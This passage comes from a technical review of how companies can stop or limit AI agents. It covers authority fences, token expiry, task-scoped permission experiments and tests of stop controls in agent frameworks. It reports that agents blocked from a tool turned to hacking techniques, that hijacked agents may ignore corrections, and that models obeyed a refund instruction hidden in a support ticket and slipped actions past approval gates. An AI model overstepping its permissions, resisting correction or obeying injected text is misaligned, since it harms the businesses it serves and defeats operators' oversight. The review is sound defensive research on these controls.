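None of the three signals proves that the agent's work has stopped. A cancellation receipt proves only that some system accepted a change in the task's status, or tried to make one. Two common standards, the Model Context Protocol (for connecting agents to tools) and Agent2Agent (for connecting agents to each other), both treat cancellation as a request that the recipient may be too late to honor. Process exit proves only that one process ended. Revocation proves only that the issuer no longer accepts one token, which may already have been used to obtain another token or to authorize a job that nobody will check again. Combining the signals doesn't help, because none of them detects the message in the queue.

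Shutting down the shared worker too would stop payroll. But if the company leaves the worker running, the old message may go through under payroll's authority, although payroll never approved it. A complete stop has to end everything that depends on A without stopping anything that B supports by itself.

### Proving that the stop is complete

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for reaching a state they call root-scoped quiescence, in which nothing can commit a new effect under one withdrawn grant, even if other work is still running. First, a central ledger retires the current version of the grant, so that nobody can use that version to issue, delegate or enlarge authority. This does not stop work that already has authority. The ledger also freezes a list of the systems involved and the messages in transit.

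Next, each provider that can commit an effect installs a fence. A provider keeps its payments and its fence in a single ordered log, so nobody has to compare clocks between systems. If *b* is the point where the fence takes hold in that log, then every payment *k* that the provider accepted under the retired grant must satisfy

*k* ≺ *b*,

where ≺ means "comes earlier in this log". A payment accepted before the fence stands, and the provider has to issue a receipt for it. The provider refuses any later attempt. The central ledger may retire the grant at 10:00 and the fence take hold at 10:01, and any payments in that minute count as accepted work that somebody has to explain.

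Messages between systems need separate treatment. One system can truthfully report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and another can truthfully report an empty inbox just before the message arrives. Both look finished, but together they aren't. Zhu and Wang therefore give every handoff a unique identifier and require that

*sent* = *T* = *accounted for*,

where *T* is the set of handoffs that the ledger froze at the start. A message counts as accounted for if the receiving system accepted it into work that it can also account for, refused it at a fence, or let it expire under an enforced deadline. The protocol compares identifiers instead of totals. If the payment system sent three messages, lost one and acknowledged another twice, the totals would match but the identifiers wouldn't.

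Each of the shared worker's jobs has a record of which grants are enough to authorize it. If either grant A or grant B is enough, written {A} or {B}, the job can move from A to B, but only through a fresh authorization for exactly the same operation. If the job needs both, written {A, B}, it loses its authority when A is revoked. In the finance example, payroll's grant wouldn't normally cover a supplier's invoice, so the worker would keep paying salaries and the payment system would refuse the leftover supplier payment.

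The protocol then gives one of three verdicts:

- *Quiescent*: every system on the list has a working fence, and the evidence accounts for all the old work.
- *Not quiescent*: there is proof that something under the old grant is still live.
- *Indeterminate*: evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, and nothing has been proved live.

No timeout, number of retries, or statement by the agent that it has stopped can turn either of the last two into the first. A dashboard that shows "stopped" when a cancellation request times out would fail this standard.

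Zhu and Wang prove that a quiescent verdict is never false if the list of systems is complete, every fence holds and every handoff leaves a record. The first condition is probably the hardest for a company to meet, because a forgotten key in a configuration file can open a route to an unlisted system. They also show that if a reachable system offers neither a full account of its pending work nor an enforceable fence, no observer can always reach the right verdict from the remaining evidence. A company whose bank accepts instructions but provides no way to query or block them may be left with "indeterminate" indefinitely, though that verdict is still useful because the operator then knows to call the bank.

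The design is at an early stage, since Zhu and Wang have run it only on a local test suite with no outside provider. Quiescence concerns only future effects, so an agent can be quiescent even after sending $3 million to the wrong account.

### Refusing an out-of-date approval

A company can get some of the protocol's protection without adopting all of it. Shajari gives an agent's authority envelope a version number that increases only when the envelope changes. Suppose a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. Before a worker submits it, new evidence leads the software to reduce the agent's trading limit, and the version becomes 42. A worker that checks only for approval would send the order. In Shajari's design, the system that protects the trade compares the version numbers and refuses the order, which then needs complete authorization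 under version 42.

The same check would catch payments still in the queue when an operator kills the accounts-payable agent. It also works for small reductions in authority. If the company lowers the release limit from $10,000 to $5,000, the payment system refuses all the old approvals, so it doesn't have to work out which ones the change affects. This is simple but a little wasteful, because even a $200 payment in the queue needs a new authorization. Software can usually grant that automatically, but if a person has to approve each payment, a queue of 300 takes a morning to clear.

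Where the version is checked matters more than the numbering. If the agent's own program compares the versions and then sends the payment, the limit may change between the two steps. The payment system can prevent this by checking the version and committing the payment as one indivisible step. According to Shajari, the strength of the guarantee depends on the commit mechanism available, and many older business systems may not offer one strong enough.

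### How many payments get through

The time that a stop takes includes the decision to act as well as propagation, the delay until the stop takes hold where payments commit. With those two separated, the number of payments exposed is

*rate* × (*detection* + *decision* + *propagation*).

Suppose an accounts-payable agent sends 5 payments a minute, and staff need 10 minutes to notice a fault and 5 to decide on a stop. If they stop the agent by waiting for a one-hour token to expire, propagation can take 60 minutes, and the exposure is 5 × (10 + 5 + 60) = 375 payments. If the payment system has a fence that takes one minute to install, the exposure falls to 5 × (10 + 5 + 1) = 80 payments. At up to $10,000 a payment, the maximum exposure is $3.75 million with token expiry and $800,000 with the fence.

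Once the fence is in place, making it faster barely helps. Nvidia claims, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that Sentry can quarantine an agent in milliseconds, but reducing propagation from a minute to almost nothing would prevent only 5 of the 80 payments. Sentry could also shorten detection when an agent tries to break out of its sandbox, but a permitted payment to the wrong account crosses no software boundary. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security vendor, similarly objects that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

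An automatic trigger would remove the 5 minutes of deciding and reduce the exposure to 55 payments. TechRadar mentions a product from Trust3 AI that can stop an agent when its security score falls below a threshold. However, an automatic trigger can also stop an agent because of a false alarm. A company can shorten the decision without automating it by letting staff stop an agent on suspicion. Okta, for example, tells customers that they needn't confirm a compromise before deactivating an agent.

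Delaying the payments can help more than any of this. If the payment system holds each payment for 10 minutes and rechecks the agent's authority before committing it, only the 30 payments from the first 6 of the 16 minutes go out. A 16-minute hold would stop them all, and few suppliers would notice the delay. The $60,000 daily limit in the sample license would let through only six payments of the maximum size, although a company with this payment volume would need a higher limit.

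tianpan.co's *the kill switch with a latency budget your incident never met* (2026) takes a stricter view of such delays. It compares "containment time", how long the switch takes to work, with "blast time", how quickly the agent does damage it can't undo. If an agent needs five seconds to do its worst and the switch takes three minutes, the damage can happen 36 times before the stop, and the post concludes that such a feature has no kill switch at all. That is a good test for a single catastrophic action, such as deleting the only copy of a database. It is too strict for payments, where a stop after 80 is a good deal better than a stop after 375.

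### The order of steps

Most people's first instinct would be to end the agent's process. Zhu and Wang's protocol starts with the authority instead. Adapted to the accounts-payable agent, and extended to cover the cleanup, the order might be:

1. Retire the agent's grant, so that it can't get new credentials or pass authority to more sub-agents.
2. Fence the payment system, then the supplier file, then outgoing email.
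3. Disable the five o'clock batch, any automatic retries, and any program that starts when the agent falls silent.
4. Revoke the credentials that the agent and its sub-agents hold, including those that other applications issued.
5. Save the logs and the state of the run, then end the agent's process and its sub-agents.
6. Cut off the network or the model if a process won't end.
7. Sort every payment since the fault began into refused, committed and unknown, and ask the bank about the unknown ones.
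8. Check every supplier record that the agent edited before anyone pays from it.
9. Report the stop as complete only when nothing is left unknown.

The payment system is fenced first because its effects are the largest and the hardest to reverse. To keep the exposure at 80 payments, that fence has to be in place within a minute of the decision, so it must be built and rehearsed beforehand. Saving the run's state preserves what may be the only list of the work it handed to others.

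A company without fences has to shut the agent down in a different order. Its best option is to disable any program that acts when the agent goes silent, then revoke the agent's credentials and end its process as fast as it can, while someone else phones the bank. It should expect a few of the agent's actions to take effect after the shutdown.

### Hard stops and orderly stops

Unlike a hard stop, an orderly stop gives the agent time to finish or tidy up, much as an industrial machine may brake before it loses power. Suppose the agent has sent 23 of a batch of 40 payments. After a hard stop, the company's records may not show which 23 it sent, so the next run could pay some suppliers twice. If an orderly stop lets the agent finish the batch, it sends another 17 payments, and some may be the faulty ones that prompted the stop.

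A company can combine the two stops by applying the hard stop at the payment system and the orderly stop to the agent. Once the payment system refuses new payments, the agent can spend a few minutes recording what it did, and the only harm it can still do to the payments is to record them incorrectly. But an orderly stop relies on the agent's cooperation. If an attacker may be controlling the agent, the company shouldn't allow those minutes, because the agent could use them to copy confidential data or alter the record.

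### Expiring credentials and active revocation

A credential that expires after a few minutes limits the damage an agent can do, even if the operator can't reach the agent or doesn't know it exists. The agent has to keep renewing the credential, and the authorization server can reject the renewal request. Okta offers short-lived tokens with narrow permissions as a replacement for permanent keys in configuration files.

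When staff decide to stop the busy payment agent, a one-hour token has 30 minutes left on average, which exposes 225 payments, and the full hour at worst, which exposes 375. A five-minute token exposes about 88 payments on average and 100 at worst. That is nearly as good as the one-minute fence, and it needs no change to the payment system as long as the system checks the token on every request.

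But short tokens make agents more dependent on the authorization server. If it fails for ten minutes, about one in six agents with one-hour tokens will lose access, but every agent with five-minute tokens will. South also points out that long tasks can outlast their first token, so agents need some way to refresh it. An agent that can refresh its token indefinitely has standing authority again, so the company has to be able to withdraw the right to refresh.

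Active revocation is faster than expiry when it works, but it depends on every server receiving the revocation and checking for it. A server that checks only whether a token is genuine and unexpired will accept a revoked one. Neither revocation nor expiry stops a payment that the bank has already scheduled and will send without checking the token again. Companies can reasonably use both, so that a token still expires if its revocation fails somewhere.

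### Withdrawing one task class

If the agent starts choosing the wrong bank for foreign payments, the company can revoke only its license for those payments. People are more willing to act early when a stop interrupts less work. An accounts manager who would hesitate to halt the whole department on a hunch may readily require approval for foreign payments again.

A company can withdraw a single class only if its systems can tell the classes apart. If an agent uses the same token to draft and release payments, the payment system may be able to distinguish the two only by the type of request, and domestic and foreign payments may share a request type. Separate credentials for each class solve this but give the company more credentials to manage. The company could instead label each request with its class, but then it has to make sure the agent can't choose the label.

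Withdrawing the license for one class of task is enough only if the fault is confined to that class, as with a bad rule for foreign payments. If hidden instructions in an invoice have taken over an agent that also matches invoices, withdrawing only its payment license leaves it able to mark a false invoice as genuine, which a clerk may then pay. A fault in the model or in a shared prompt could also affect every class. In such cases it is safer to withdraw all the agent's licenses and restore them one at a time.

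An agent may also respond badly to losing one tool. Help Net Security reports that, according to Nvidia, agents can stray from their tasks when they meet a blocked action, a bug or a missing tool. TechRadar refers to recent reports that agents with harmless assignments, such as collecting data on Canadian divorce records, turned to hacking techniques when they hit an obstacle. An agent that loses its payment tool but still has an invoice to pay is in a similar position. When a company withdraws a task class, it should therefore also take the task off the agent's list, tell the agent that a person will handle it, and watch for attempts to complete it another way.

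### Steering instead of stopping

Steering means correcting an agent while it continues to work, for instance by refusing one step and explaining why, or by adding an instruction to its next turn. When the fault is an ordinary one, such as misreading an ambiguous instruction or failing to find a purchase order, a kill switch throws away hours of good work and doesn't fix the cause. A short message might fix it in seconds. Steering also avoids leaving a batch half-finished, and because it disrupts so little, staff or software can use it at the first sign of trouble instead of waiting until they are sure.

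The company's correction is only more text for the model to read. A hijacked agent is already following an attacker's text, and nothing guarantees that it will give the correction more weight. It may even acknowledge the correction and carry on. A hijacked agent therefore needs a hard stop that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

In the first few minutes, staff often can't tell a confused agent from a hijacked one, since either may try to pay an unfamiliar account. The fence reduces this problem because the company can block payments immediately, then send the correction and see what the agent does. If the agent drops the payment and reports the missing purchase order, the company can restore its license after a check. If the agent tries another way to make the payment, the company should shut it down fully at once. Steering without a fence is reasonable for work such as matching invoices,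 where the company can undo a mistake by running the job again.

### Legal revocation

Disabling an agent's credentials doesn't necessarily settle what it had authority to do for the company. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that technical controls can determine which resources an agent reaches, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. Legal revocation would end the agent's authority to bind the company, as when a firm tells its suppliers that a former buyer no longer acts for it. Notice matters because, under ordinary agency law, a firm can remain bound to an outsider who reasonably believes that the authority continues. It is less clear how courts would apply this to software. Blycha and colleagues propose bringing the legal and technical grants closer together by registering each agent to an identified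 legal person and checking its acts against legal instruments as they happen. They also argue that a responsible director could not approve an agent capable of unauthorized, irreversible actions unless there were measures to limit and revoke its authority. A company that stops its accounts-payable agent should tell the suppliers and banks that deal with it, record the time, and name a person who now speaks for the company.

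## Experiments on permissions set task by task

A license for one class of task is useful only if somebody can work out which permissions the task needs. An agent with too few permissions can't do the work, and one with too many can do things nobody asked for. The most direct tests of this come from one researcher, Halil Burak Noyan, who built a set of example tasks and measured how well software could assign permissions to them. Other experiments measure the quality of an agent's work or test software that changes its authority. No agent in these experiments earned autonomy on live business tasks.

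### The 600 tasks

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, invents a software company with six departments and 600 requests that its employees might send to an agent. A language model wrote the requests from the company's policy document, without seeing the list of 15 permissions. In a separate step, a model labeled each request with the smallest set of permissions it needed, which was two to four for most requests. Each permission matches a credential or control that a real company could use, such as access to a database or the ability to send email outside the company.

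In the first version, 46 requests needed a permission that the department was not allowed to have. Most of these requests were reasonable, and the department's limits were wrong. Analysts, for example, needed web access to fetch outside data. Noyan revised the policy and the limits, generated the requests again, and found only three conflicts. A company that derives its limits from job descriptions would probably make similar omissions, and checking the limits against generated requests takes little effort and can find them.

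The labels are less certain than the limits. One reviewer relabeled 60 of the requests without seeing the model's answers, and the full permission set matched for 68% of them. The same reviewer then settled the disagreements and attributed half of them to human error, which raised the match to 85%. So perhaps one in seven of the unreviewed labels still contains an error, and any error rate measured against them is approximate.

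### One request through three layers

In Noyan's design, an agent gets a permission only if three layers allow it. The role ceiling is the most that any agent in the department may have. The task classifier is a model that reads the request and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. The third layer is a short list of forbidden combinations. Noyan recommends requiring a classifier confidence of 0.8 for high-risk permissions, 0.6 for medium-risk ones and 0.4 for low-risk ones.

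Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find the failed orders in the database, post them to the courier's website and email the courier. The request and the confidence scores below are invented, but the ceiling, thresholds and rules are Noyan's.

| Permission | In Engineering's ceiling? | Confidence | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the database | Yes | 0.95 | 0.8 | Granted |
| Send web requests | Yes | 0.90 | 0.8 | Removed by the combination rule |
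| Send external email | No | 0.92 | 0.8 | Refused by the ceiling |
| Propose a code change | Yes | 0.55 | 0.8 | Refused by the classifier |
| Read an uploaded file | Yes | 0.10 | 0.4 | Refused by the classifier |

Engineering's ceiling allows 13 of the 15 permissions. The classifier narrows these to two, database access and web requests. An agent with both could send customer data to an outside website, so the third layer removes web requests. The agent can find the failed orders but can't tell the courier about them, so the engineer has to do that or ask for an exception. If an analyst had sent the same request, the agent would have kept both permissions, because the company's policy lets analysts combine them.

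### How often the permissions were wrong

The later paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), tests the design on 100 of the requests and uses the other 500 for training. It compares three classifiers: a simple model based on word frequencies, the commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5 given six worked examples, and RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model that a company could run itself. Training RoBERTa-large took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

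| Classifier | Requests with an excess permission | Requests missing a needed one | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% | 0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.90 |

Precision here is the share of grants that the task needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. Haiku leaves fewer tasks without a permission they need, while RoBERTa-large grants fewer unneeded permissions. Which is better depends on what happens when a permission is missing. If a colleague can add it in a minute, the stricter RoBERTa-large is preferable.

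Before running the experiment, Noyan set a standard for real use: fewer than 10% of requests could lack a permission they needed, and precision had to be at least 0.90. No setting of any classifier met both requirements. The strictest setting of RoBERTa-large reached a precision of 0.94, but 27% of requests lacked a needed permission. Letting a fixed list of rules decide on external email reduced that share to 18% with the same precision. The test had only 100 requests, so small differences between settings mean little. For example, a measured rate of 21% is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 30%.

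Noyan scores each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, and an agent that holds all 15 has a total exposure of 31 points. The role ceiling alone, as in ordinary access control, removes 28% of this exposure, while the ceiling and classifier together remove 84%. This is the best experimental evidence so far for authorizing agents by task instead of by role.

The exposure score is flawed, though, because it also rewards removing permissions that the task needs. An agent with no permissions would score a perfect 100%. Adding the ceiling to the classifier improved the score by 0.2 points, all from two requests that lost a permission they needed. With both layers in place, 23% of requests lacked at least one permission they needed.

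### What the forbidden combinations added

The combination rules made no difference in the main test, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then applied the rules directly to the role ceilings to see whether they would help if an attacker got past the classifier. The rules reduced the exposure of three departments by 12% to 14% and had no effect on the other three.

They also blocked legitimate work, including 6% of Engineering's requests, 22% of Security's and 31% of those from Data and Analytics. Of the 57 blocked requests, 56 would never have used both halves of a forbidden pair. A Security agent that needed only web access lost it because its department was also allowed to read the database.

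A check made while the agent works, like the one Kaptein and colleagues propose, would avoid most of this by blocking web access only after the agent had actually read the database. Noyan recommends this version but has not tested it, since it needs a live agent.

### What a missing permission costs

No agent attempted any of the 600 tasks, so the reduction in completed tasks is inferred from the missing permissions. A real agent without a permission might fail, ask for help or find another way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that the permissions a task needs depend on the plan. An agent can prepare a report on the company's own machines or send the records to an outside service, and only the second plan requires permission to disclose them. Noyan's labels give one set of permissions for each request, so they may count a workable alternative as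 a failure.

Long tasks create a different problem because the classifier sees only the opening request. An agent investigating a fault may begin by reading a support ticket and learn that it needs to read the source code and run a program. It must then stop, unless the company has granted those permissions in advance to every agent that investigates a fault.

A better measure of the burden would be the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses. On Noyan's test set, an agent could complete at most 77% of tasks with no interventions, and only if the labels were right and the agent made no other mistake. If a company handled 1,000 such requests a day, about 230 would need a person, which is still far fewer than if people approved every action.

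### Harm within the right permissions

Even a perfect classifier would leave most of the remaining exposure. With both the ceiling and the classifier in place, an average request in Noyan's test still has 4.85 of the original 31 points of exposure. Only about 0.5 of those points come from excess permissions. The rest come from permissions that the tasks need, which an agent can also misuse.

Zhou and Zhang give an example in which a user allows an agent to send a summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. If the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail server finds a valid credential and delivers it. The equivalent in accounts payable is an agent with permission to pay sending money to the wrong account. Limits on amounts and recipients can prevent some of these errors, but none of Noyan's 15 permissions has such a limit or allows an agent to move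 money. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about licenses to read and send information than about licenses to release payments.

The 600 requests also included no attempts to deceive the classifier. Someone who can alter a request may be able to get the classifier to grant every permission up to the role ceiling, apart from the forbidden combinations. Instructions hidden in a document that the agent opens later would not have this effect, because the permissions have already been set. But an accounts-payable agent often starts work when an invoice arrives by email. If the company passes that email to the classifier as the request, a fraudster can write part of the request by sending an invoice.

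### Tests of changing authority

Shajari's design adjusts an agent's authority envelope as the evidence for it changes. Its prototype is built on an open-source trading program, and Shajari ran 48 automated tests on it with a simulated broker. In the simplest, the prototype passed an order for a listed share but refused an order for options and one for an unauthorized product. Neither refused order reached the broker.

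In a test of the market-disruption example, the agent's limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 per order, and it could only propose orders in a practice account. The agent regained its normal authority when the market returned to normal. A change to a dashboard's color theme had no effect, as intended. The software also rejected an order approved before a reduction in the agent's authority, without calling the broker.

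Shajari also applied two company policies to the same evidence about one agent. The cautious policy allowed practice orders of up to $1,000, and the more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. A license therefore depends on both the evidence and how much risk the company decides to accept.

These tests show that the software follows its rules. Shajari wrote both the rules and the expected results, so the tests can't show whether $1,000 was a sensible limit or whether the agent trades worse in an unfamiliar market. They cover reducing and restoring authority, but not raising it step by step from a low starting level, which is what earning a license involves. Recomputing an agent's authority is unlikely to slow anything down. It took less than four microseconds, although Shajari measured this in a different configuration, with no network or broker involved.

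*AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) comes closer to comparing products. Hong ran 28 synthetic trials of AZOWL, a system for giving agents authority over one task at a time, alongside an application built with LangGraph, a common framework for agents. Both blocked unauthorized handoffs of work between agents. When a delivery address changed after a person had approved it, neither sent anything. Each system ran only once per condition, and the services that would have received the changes were mock-ups. Still, the equal results suggest that a company can build these controls into an ordinary framework if it writes the extra code.

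### The Digital Apprentice pilot

Weber and Taneja propose a promotion rule that depends on how often people correct an agent. Their pilot measured the quality of written answers, using 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, and did not test the rule. One language model wrote the answers, and another scored them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, including tone, faithfulness to the source material and whether the advice was practical.

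With simple retrieval from a collection of professional documents, the average score was 0.717. Generating several answers and picking the best raised it to 0.780, and combining different answers raised it to 0.803. The average reached 0.957 after the researchers turned the documents into explicit guidance on method and style. Part of the gain from picking the best answer may be an artifact, because the same model ranked the answers and scored them. When a model scores the answer it ranked highest, the average rises even if the model's preferences are partly noise.

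A second test used prompts on an unfamiliar topic. The average fell slightly, to 0.930, but the score for practical advice was only 0.770. The method that combines answers raised that score to 0.905 and the average to 0.957. An agent promoted on its average score could therefore have a serious weakness in one part of its work. With so few prompts and no confidence intervals, the exact differences are uncertain.

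One of the six qualities, "safety boundary", meant that an answer was not coercive, offered no diagnosis and kept to an appropriate scope. It did not cover whether an agent stayed within its permissions. The pilot did not promote or demote any agent, and no answer had an effect outside the test. A high score may be a reason to let an agent draft more, but it is weak evidence for letting the agent act alone.

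### Whether an earned record lasts

Granting a task-class license assumes that an agent's record predicts its later work, and none of these experiments tests that assumption. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that one success on a test does not show whether an agent would succeed at the same task tomorrow, with different wording, or after a change to its tools. It suggests that agents meet minimum standards of consistency and safety before they move from a pilot to live work. A company would have to repeat and vary the same task, as well as collect more examples of it.

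A model update is the hardest case. In one of Shajari's tests, replacing the model reduced the agent's authority because the old evaluation no longer applied. This is a sensible precaution, but the test did not measure whether the new model performed worse. Khan and Kumar K S suggest replaying old tasks, but this is only a proposal. To test it, a company could let an agent earn a license under one model, switch to the next version, and compare the errors in live work with those predicted from the old record and the replayed tasks.

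A limited search of research preprints found no field trial of earned autonomy, in which agents gain or lose authority over real tasks according to their record. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the nearest case, an agent that sorts incoming documents for a public-sector organization and sends each to the right person. The design allowed for a human check before each document went out, but the organization omitted this check from the live system. The task was repetitive, success was easy to define, and a person received every document and could presumably notice a mistake. If the agent had written directly to an official case record, the design would have called for a further safeguard. The case supports choosing autonomy by task class, but it does not show that good supervised work predicted good unsupervised work.

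There may also have been few agents to study. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Agents have improved since then, so the figure may be out of date. But if a person has to intervene every ten steps, the agent's record covers only supervised work, and a company that wants to know how the agent behaves alone has to collect separate evidence.

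## Experiments on stopping agents

Researchers have tested stops more directly than they have tested earned autonomy. A small program can often show whether a stop works. Some experiments check whether the software around a model holds back its actions, and others check whether the model obeys when told to stop. Neither kind gives much reason to trust the stop controls built into agent frameworks.

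### Six frameworks and four conditions

An agent framework is a library for building agents. It runs the agent's loop, calls its tools, and supplies controls such as approval gates, cancellation and timeouts. In July 2026 Khan tested these controls in six open-source frameworks against the four conditions operators expect a stop to meet: no action that needs approval happens during a pause, a rejected action never happens, resuming repeats no action, and no action happens after a reported cancellation or timeout.

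No framework met all four. Khan ran these tests with short programs, not a language model, and the programs' tools write a line to a log when a real tool would send the email or capture the payment. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure, and every result was the same in at least three separate environments. In the table, "yes" means the fault occurred.

| Framework | Another action runs during an approval pause | Resuming repeats an action | An action lands after cancellation | An action lands after a timeout |
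|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with blocking tools | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, with blocking tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, with blocking tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, with blocking tools | No; it won't accept a timeout on a blocking tool |
| CrewAI | No gate to test, since people review only after the tool has run | Not tested | Yes, with blocking tools | The action lands, and the error arrives only afterwards |

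The fault in the first column also makes rejection useless, because the action has already happened by the time a person rejects it.

LangGraph can repeat actions because it resumes by running the interrupted step again from the beginning, as its documentation explains. Suppose one step of the accounts-payable agent pays a supplier and then asks a person to approve the confirmation email. When the person approves the email, the step starts over and pays the supplier a second time. Three of the other frameworks keep a record of completed work and don't have this problem.

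Whether cancellation works depends on how the tool was written. Python can interrupt an asynchronous tool, which regularly returns control to the framework. A blocking tool runs on its own thread until it finishes, so the framework can report a cancellation while the tool still makes a payment. In JavaScript, even asynchronous tools kept running after cancellation. An operator pressing "cancel" cannot see which kind of tool is running.

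The timeout results show that better designs are possible. The OpenAI framework doesn't allow a timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, so the developer learns about the problem before the agent runs. CrewAI accepts the timeout, waits past the deadline while the action completes, and then reports a timeout.

The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who also built the remedy it recommends. The test programs accompany the paper, so others can check the results without paying for a model. The table applies only to the framework versions Khan tested, and frameworks change quickly. Khan leaves it to the maintainers to say which faults are bugs and which are design choices, though the distinction matters little to an operator who has just rejected a payment.

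### How an action escapes an approval gate

Suppose the framework runs two branches of the accounts-payable agent's step at once to save time. One asks a person to approve a $12,000 payment, and the other emails the supplier to say that the money is on its way. The approval gate suspends only its own branch, so the email goes out while the console shows the run as paused. If the person then rejects the payment, the supplier has already been told to expect it. The result is worse if the second branch releases another payment.

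A faster reviewer wouldn't help, because in every failed test the framework finished the step before it returned control to anyone who could answer. In one demonstration, a message reached a web server 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection. Khan also varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the action ran during the pause every time.

Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval gate and one to three actions, to find out which actions run during the approval pause. All 577 actions in the same step as the gate but on another branch ran. None of the 331 actions scheduled for later steps on other branches did, and neither did any of the 363 actions after the gate on its own branch.

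A developer can therefore protect a payment by making the gate run before it, but not by running the gate in parallel with it. This is easy to get right in a fixed workflow, but in some frameworks the model decides which tools to call together, so the developer doesn't know in advance whether the gate will run first.

Khan argues that any framework has three options if it runs branches in parallel and its gate pauses only one of them. It can make every action in the step wait for the gate, which gives up the speed of running them together. It can let some actions take effect without waiting for the gate. Or it can check each action against the pending decision just before it takes effect. The check could be part of the framework, but Khan prefers a separate program because a company may use several frameworks and versions at once.

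### How often it happens

An action can escape this way only if the model requests it in the same turn as something else. Khan wrote ten tasks, ran each 100 times per model, and counted how often the model requested a consequential action together with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs, Llama 3.3 in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in none.

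These averages combine tasks with very different rates. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75% of its runs on a cleanup task and never on a transfer task. Claude never combined them on the cleanup task but did so in 34% of its runs on the transfer task. A company therefore can't assume that a model with a low average will be safe on the company's own tasks.

Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause the fault, 300 runs per model. An action escaped during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs (18%): 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. Whenever a model combined the calls, the action escaped. That was close to inevitable, because the test program put the gate on one branch and the consequential action on the branch next to it. The results show that the fault occurs with real models, but the 18% rate is for tasks chosen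 to provoke it. GPT-4o produced similar results on two other frameworks, with 121 escapes on LlamaIndex and 143 on LangGraph.js, each in 300 runs.

The pattern was rare on more natural tasks. τ-bench is a set of customer-service tasks, written by other researchers, in which an agent handles orders and airline bookings. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools. In 71 of them the model requested a consequential action, never alongside a harmless lookup. Both models tended to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time.

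This is only partly reassuring, because it is a tendency of the models that no framework enforces. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 consequential turns. When Khan gave it tasks that needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Paying a supplier and sending a confirmation is a similar task, so accounts payable may be more exposed than the τ-bench results suggest.

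An attacker can also cause the pattern deliberately. Khan hid a refund instruction in a support ticket and gave the ticket to four models 100 times each. GPT-4o followed the instruction 95 times, Llama 19 times, Claude 7 times and Gemini never. In all 121 cases, the refund went through while the run was supposedly waiting for approval. Public bug reports describe repeated actions and failed cancellations, but Khan found no user reports of an action going through during an approval pause. Users may not have noticed, or it may rarely happen.

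### Whether a sturdier engine would help

Engineers often recommend a durable-execution engine for such faults, because it records each completed step so that a workflow can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a widely used engine, and it prevented the repeated actions. A completed action happened only once, even after Khan shut down the program and made a new one replay the workflow's full history.

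The other faults remained. An action on a parallel branch still ran while the workflow waited for approval, and Temporal's documentation never suggests that the action would wait. Cancellation worked for a task that regularly reported back to Temporal, because a task receives the cancellation when it reports back. A task that didn't report back completed its action after the cancellation, and one that ran past its deadline completed its action after the timeout. Temporal documents both behaviors. An engine like Temporal is a good way to avoid paying an invoice twice, but a company needs something more to stop payments.

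### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small separate program that every tool must ask before it acts. It is a form of fence. Each request names the run, identifies the action with a key, and states whether a person has to approve it. SoundGate then works through its checks in order:

- If the operator has cancelled the run, it refuses.
- If it has already released the same action, it refuses the repeat.
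- If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
- If the action needs approval, it holds the request until a person decides.
- Otherwise, it releases the action.

When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no action escaped and none of the hidden refund instructions succeeded. SoundGate blocked every fault that Khan had found in the six frameworks. It also released all 20 of the legitimate changes that the agent requested in 20 τ-bench episodes, and each check took about a millisecond.

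All of this depends on every effect passing through the gate, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool can still act after a stop. The connecting code is only 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that needs it in a large company's software could take far longer than writing it.

The operating system can make such an omission less dangerous by blocking the tools from contacting anything on the network except the gate. A forgotten tool then produces an error the first time it tries to act. But some actions don't use the network. An older accounts system, for example, may write a payment file to a shared folder, and another program then sends it to the bank. The company would have to restrict access to that folder as well.

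The invoice number is a sensible key for a payment because it stays the same when the agent tries again. If the software created a new key for each attempt, SoundGate would treat every retry as a new payment. But if the company pays one invoice in two installments, the second needs its own key, or SoundGate will reject it as a duplicate. If SoundGate is down, no payments go out. Khan considers this the right choice for irreversible actions, though a finance department may want a backup before the end of the month.

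### Work that was already scheduled

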